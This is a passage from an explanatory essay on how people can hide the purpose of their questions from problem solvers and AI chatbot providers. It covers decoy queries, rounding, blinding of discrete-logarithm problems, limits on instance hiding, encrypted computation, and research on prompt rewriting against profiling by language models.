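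The capacity of the channel C is one bit for every merger, so the asker can't use it to choose between them. Each merger leaves two possible requests, and the problem determines which one the asker sends, so both column maxima are 1. An asker who knows K but not how common each purpose is can use the cascade KC instead. For each merger, the column maxima of KC add up to the factor in the last column of the table, and these factors differ between mergers.

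The useless merger, which combines airflow and heat, also requires the most answers. Those two categories make up 75% of problems, so the solver has to produce an average of 1.75 answers per request, compared with 1.625 for either of the other mergers.

Engineers often make different problems look the same unintentionally, by stating them in dimensionless numbers. Water in a narrow pipe and air in a wide duct can have the same Reynolds number, which compares a fluid's momentum with its viscosity. A solver who sees only this number and the shape of the channel cannot tell which fluid is flowing. This would not disguise the airliner described earlier, because its speed, given as 80% of the speed of sound, is already dimensionless.

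### Rounding and noise

The asker can round a measurement, such as a temperature, or add random noise to it. Issa and colleagues find that grouping values, as rounding does, generally limits maximal leakage better than adding independent noise. Maximal leakage is the largest leak about any secret connected to the input.

In the extreme case, where the quantity can take any value, the maximal leakage is infinite, because however much independent noise the asker adds, there are unlimited possible values far enough apart for the solver to distinguish. Real quantities have limited ranges, which makes the difference smaller. Suppose a temperature lies between 0 and 1,000 °C, and the asker uses one of two methods that can each be wrong by up to 50 degrees. Rounding to the middle of a 100-degree band gives ten possible outputs and a maximal factor of 10. Adding noise that is equally likely to be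 anything from −50 to +50 degrees gives a factor of 11.

The gap can be larger for long specifications. Suppose one lists many features, each equally likely to be yes or no, and the asker can tolerate errors in 11% of them. By the formulas of Issa and colleagues, changing each feature independently leaks at least 0.78 bits per feature. If the asker instead sends the closest match from a well-chosen list of standard specifications, the leak can approach 0.50 bits per feature as the specification gets longer. Few engineers could accept that many errors, but the same principle favours choosing a standard part over altering each dimension at random.

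Noise also becomes less effective if the asker poses the same problem repeatedly, because the solver can average the noisy versions to get close to the true value. Rounding avoids this because it gives the same output every time.

### Problems posed for no purpose

The asker can also send decoys by tossing a coin before each request. On heads they send the real problem, and on tails they send one of the three problems at random and postpone the real one. The solver then receives the real problem with probability 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 and each of the others with probability 1/6. Under the cascade, the solver has a 0.552 chance of guessing the purpose from a single request, a factor of about 1.10. The capacity is again one bit, since the three column maxima of 2/3 add up to 2.

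Half the requests are wasted, so the asker needs about twice as many, and the solver learns something from each. With two real problems from one asker, the solver could guess the purpose correctly with probability 0.80. With four requests, of which two on average are real, the probability falls to 0.63. The protection is worthwhile, but it weakens as requests accumulate, because each purpose still produces its own mixture of problems.

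An asker who knows K can reveal less by choosing decoys to suit the purpose. If half of all requests are decoys, the following choices make every asker's requests 30% airflow, 30% heat and 40% membrane.

| Purpose | Decoys about airflow | Decoys about heat | Decoys about membranes |
|---|---|---|---|
| aircraft | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| power station | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| water plant | 60% | 35% | 5% |

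All the rows of the resulting channel are identical, so if the asker draws each request independently, the solver learns nothing about the purpose from any number of them. The column maxima of K add up to 1.75, which means that to hide the purpose completely, the asker must send an average of at least 1.75 requests for each real one. At least three requests in seven must therefore be decoys. If there were a hundred purposes and each produced only its own specialised problem, the sum would be 100, and the asker would have to send a hundred requests for each real one. Hiding the purpose therefore takes the fewest decoys when purposes already share most of their problems, which is also when the asker has the least need for decoys.

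Decoys can also hide a silence like the one Flyorov noticed in the physics journals. Issa and colleagues analyse dummy packets that keep network traffic at or above a minimum rate. By their formula, if a company sends between three and six requests a week, the number alone reveals up to two bits a week, because it has four possible values. If the company adds decoys so that it always sends six, the number reveals nothing.

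### Whether solvers can spot the decoys

These calculations assume that the solver cannot tell a decoy from a real problem. The best evidence on this comes from TrackMeNot, a browser extension that hides a person's web searches among automatic ones. It first takes its decoy phrases from news feeds and popular searches, then gradually replaces them with words from the results of the person's own searches.

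In *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, Peddinti and Saxena replayed a month of searches from each of 60 users in the AOL logs while TrackMeNot generated decoy searches. They trained standard classifiers on each person's previous two months of searches and on a separate set of decoys. On average, the classifiers identified 48.88% of the real searches and misclassified only 0.02% of the decoys as real. The share of real searches identified ranged from under 10% for some people to 100% for others.

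More decoys did not reliably help. For one simulated user, the best classifier found 56.25% of the real searches at every decoy rate, up to ten a minute, although another classifier found almost none at the highest rates. Knowing the person's search history mattered more. When Peddinti and Saxena trained the classifiers on someone else's searches, the classifiers identified none of the real searches for any of three users. A solver meeting an asker for the first time would similarly lack the asker's history.

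*Distortion Search, A Web Search Privacy Heuristic* (2025) reports that four classifiers distinguished TrackMeNot's decoys from AOL searches with 72% to 84% accuracy. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the searches were real, because a classifier that labels every search real can also score well when most of them are. Both tests also combined real searches from 2006 with later decoys, so some of the accuracy may come from references to newer events, which a real search engine could not use to identify decoys.

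Decoy technical questions would probably be harder to write than decoy search phrases. An engineer's later questions use the dimensions and materials settled in earlier ones, so a convincing decoy may have to belong to a whole imaginary project. Jeong and colleagues take a step in this direction with a defence for research agents. It runs decoy prompts on related topics alongside the real one, and can base them on an invented person with conflicting traits. Each decoy sends the agent to its own set of websites, so even one decoy roughly doubles the work.

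A decoy can also suggest a worse purpose than the real one. Peddinti and Saxena mention the concern that TrackMeNot might search for bombings or drug use on behalf of someone who would never search for them.

### Disguising the problem

Decoys leave the real problem in view, but the asker can also disguise it. *On Hiding Information from an Oracle*, by Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian, studies a weak player who wants the answer to a problem and a powerful player, the oracle, who will solve any problem it receives. The weak player turns the real problem into a different one, sends that, and converts the oracle's answer into the answer to the real problem. The disguise works if the oracle cannot infer the original problem from the one it receives. Later work calls this method "instance hiding".

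Discrete logarithms are a good example. Take the powers of 2 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 11. The results are 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1, after which the pattern repeats. The discrete logarithm of 9 is 6, because 9 is sixth in the list. For a well-chosen prime with hundreds of digits in place of 11, nobody knows a practical way to find the exponent on an ordinary computer. Suppose the asker wants the discrete logarithm of 9:

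1. The asker secretly picks a random number from 0 to 9, say 7.
2. The seventh power of 2 leaves a remainder of 7. The asker multiplies 9 by 7 to get 63, which leaves 8, and sends 8.
3. The solver replies that the discrete logarithm of 8 is 3.
4. The asker subtracts the secret number, 3 − 7 = −4. Exponents repeat every ten steps, so the asker adds 10 and gets 6.

To blind the problem, the asker multiplies the number by the seventh power of 2, which adds 7 to the exponent, and then subtracts 7 from the solver's answer. The secret number, here 7, is equally likely to be any of the ten possible values, so the solver is equally likely to receive any number from 1 to 10, whatever the original was. Every entry in the channel matrix is therefore 1/10, the column maxima add up to 1, and the capacity is zero bits. No secret can leak through the choice of number, however it is correlated with the problem.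 Blinding takes little extra work, and the asker can check the final answer by raising 2 to that power.

The solver still learns that someone wants a discrete logarithm, and for which prime. This may reveal a lot about the purpose, because a well-known reason to compute them is to break certain kinds of encryption. If the prime comes from a published standard, the solver can also look up which systems use it.

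### Why hard problems resist disguise

Many practical problems, such as scheduling and vehicle routing, are NP-hard, meaning that they are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990) summarizes the main result of Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian, which is that an asker with ordinary computing power cannot get the value of an NP-hard function from a solver while hiding everything except the size of the problem, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The hierarchy is a series of classes of problems, each including the one below, and most researchers believe that it never collapses, meaning that each class also contains problems that the one below does not.

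The argument is simplest for a scheme that sends a single question and always works. If the scheme hides everything but the size, any two problems of the same size must be able to produce the same disguised question. Anyone could then use one solved question to prove the answer to every problem of that size. In the example above, once everyone knows that the discrete logarithm of 8 is 3, anyone can prove that the logarithm of 9 is 6 by revealing that the secret number 7 turns 9 into 8. For an NP-hard problem, even negative answers would have short proofs, including the answer that no timetable meets all the deadlines. Researchers doubt that such proofs always exist, and if they did, the hierarchy would collapse.

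The theorem applies only to perfect hiding, so it does not rule out a scheme that reveals a negligible amount more than the size, or one that reveals the size and a few other features. *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* also reports positive results when the asker divides the work among several solvers, including a model in which the solvers may collude before the questions begin but not afterward. In practice, the asker would have to trust rival companies not to share what they were asked.

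Where a size-only scheme does exist, the solver's view depends on the problem only through its size, so the scheme leaks exactly as much about the purpose as the size does. If every purpose produces the same range of sizes, the leak is zero. With *m* possible sizes, the factor is at most *m*, as with *m* standard forms, and an asker can reduce it to 1 by padding every problem to the same size.

The size of a disguised problem can alone reveal everything that matters. Suppose an asker converts all airflow, heat and membrane problems into sets of equations and disguises them perfectly, but the membrane problems always produce larger sets. The solver can then recognise a membrane problem by its size. This has the same effect as merging airflow with heat, and the factor is still 1.375.

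### Computing on encrypted data

With homomorphic encryption, the asker encrypts the problem, the solver computes on the encrypted data without seeing the problem or the answer, and the asker decrypts the result. This does not contradict the theorem, because the encrypted message contains the whole problem and only the difficulty of breaking the encryption protects it. A solver that could solve every NP-hard problem could break the encryption.

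Encrypted arithmetic takes far more computation than ordinary arithmetic. A program running on encrypted data also cannot stop early when a problem turns out to be easy, so it must run long enough for the hardest case of that size. The company may still see the size of the message and which program the asker chose.

A related technique, private information retrieval, lets someone fetch an entry from a database without revealing which one. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2025) notes that traditional versions require a lot of computation and need the server's cooperation. They also work only if the database already contains the answer, so they suit a table of material properties better than a new design problem.

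Yang, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) object in *PromptPET* that private computation assumes some trust in the company that provides it, which may be the party the user wants protection from. A further limitation for domain-restricted AI is that encryption hides the problem from whoever runs the computer, but the AI's calculation still uses the real problem. If the AI would infer a water plant from an unencrypted membrane question, it makes the same inference in encrypted form, and that inference can affect the answer. Only the asker can read the result, so the operator learns nothing, but the AI can still infer as much about people as it could without encryption. Blinding, by contrast, keeps the original problem from the AI itself.

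### Rewriting prompts

Most people ask chatbots questions in ordinary language, where exact blinding is impossible. Several research groups have built programs that run on the user's computer and rewrite a prompt before sending it. *PromptGraph* (2026) distinguishes the risk that the provider recovers the hidden words from the risk that it infers a sensitive attribute from the rest of the prompt while those words stay hidden. The second is a leak about a correlated secret, and deleting words may not affect it. In the three-purpose example, the problems contain no names of purposes, so a program that removed such names would leave the factor at 1.375.

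Yang and colleagues give the example of a 35-year-old in Mountain View who was just diagnosed with depression and asks for a therapist nearby. Removing the age and town leaves the diagnosis, and removing the word "depression" still leaves a recent diagnosis and a search for a therapist. When they asked a language model to profile prompts without personal identifiers, it still assigned an average of 1.93 advertising labels to each.

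For the largest of these tests, Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described themselves and asked a language model to infer each person's country, gender and age group from the rest. They measured performance by F1, which combines how often the model's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds, where 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, well above what always guessing the most common answer would achieve. Most of the information about country and gender was already present in the first 5% of a history.

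The score for country may overstate what indirect clues reveal. The filter looked for statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, but not country. According to the introduction, the researchers also removed place names, but the methods section describes using the place-name detector only to count disclosures. The histories also included languages other than English, and someone who writes in Portuguese is easy to assign to Brazil.

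The score for gender is better evidence of a correlated leak, and its errors show which correlations the model relied on. The model tended to associate technical topics with men, and it misidentified half of the women as men. A technical question with no personal details can therefore still reveal the gender of someone who fits the model's pattern, or produce a false profile of someone who doesn't.

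People don't seem to do much better when they rewrite text themselves. In *Beyond PII* (2025), participants often changed the meaning of a text without preventing a model from inferring the personal attribute. Rescriber, a tool that replaces personal identifiers, also failed, although it wasn't built for this task. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) reviews other attacks and concludes that people often overestimate how well such editing works.

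Yang and colleagues compared four treatments on 2,182 real prompts. A small language model found the sensitive parts, and GPT-4.1 acted as the provider, answering each prompt and profiling its author. On scales from 0 to 1, the privacy score measures how much the profile changed, and the usefulness score how much of the original answer remained.

| Treatment of the sensitive parts | Privacy | Usefulness | Prompts scoring well on both |
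|---|---|---|---|
| leave unchanged | 0.21 | 0.90 | 21.1% |
| delete | 0.59 | 0.63 | 39.4% |
| replace with a broader term | 0.70 | 0.65 | 51.2% |
| replace with a false alternative | 0.62 | 0.67 | 41.9% |
| keep, and add a decoy request | 0.77 | 0.76 | 73.7% |

The unchanged prompts do not score exactly 0 and 1, partly because the model's profiles and answers vary from one run to the next.

Deleting sensitive facts from a question makes the answer less useful, because people mostly mention such facts when the answer depends on them. Yang and colleagues rated how much each sensitive part mattered to the request. By one measure, deleting the most important third reduced usefulness nearly five times as much as deleting the least important third.

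They also trained a system to choose the best treatment for each part. It chose decoys 84.8% of the time and did well on 73.8% of prompts, almost the same as using decoys throughout. In 17.5% of prompts, the answer remained useful but the provider could still build a similar profile, even though the system had altered an average of 3.1 sensitive parts in each. Yang and colleagues conclude that the provider must have used the surrounding context, as we would expect when the secret is correlated with the rest of the prompt.

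The high privacy score for decoys should be read with some caution. In the therapist example, the program adds a request for a dentist, has the chatbot answer both separately, and discards the answer about the dentist. The score averages over the labels that the provider infers, so a decoy can improve it even if the true label is still in the profile. The protection is much smaller when measured by how well the provider can guess the true label. The system uses 656 possible labels. If all were equally likely beforehand, a provider that sees one real request and one perfect decoy can guess the real label half the time, which is 328 times as often as without seeing the requests. Without the decoy it would be 656 times as often, so the decoy removes only one of the roughly 9.4 bits that the provider would otherwise learn. A provider that compares several prompts from the same person might be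 able to remove the decoys, since the need for a therapist is likely to recur and a randomly chosen decoy is not. Yang and colleagues leave such comparisons to future work.
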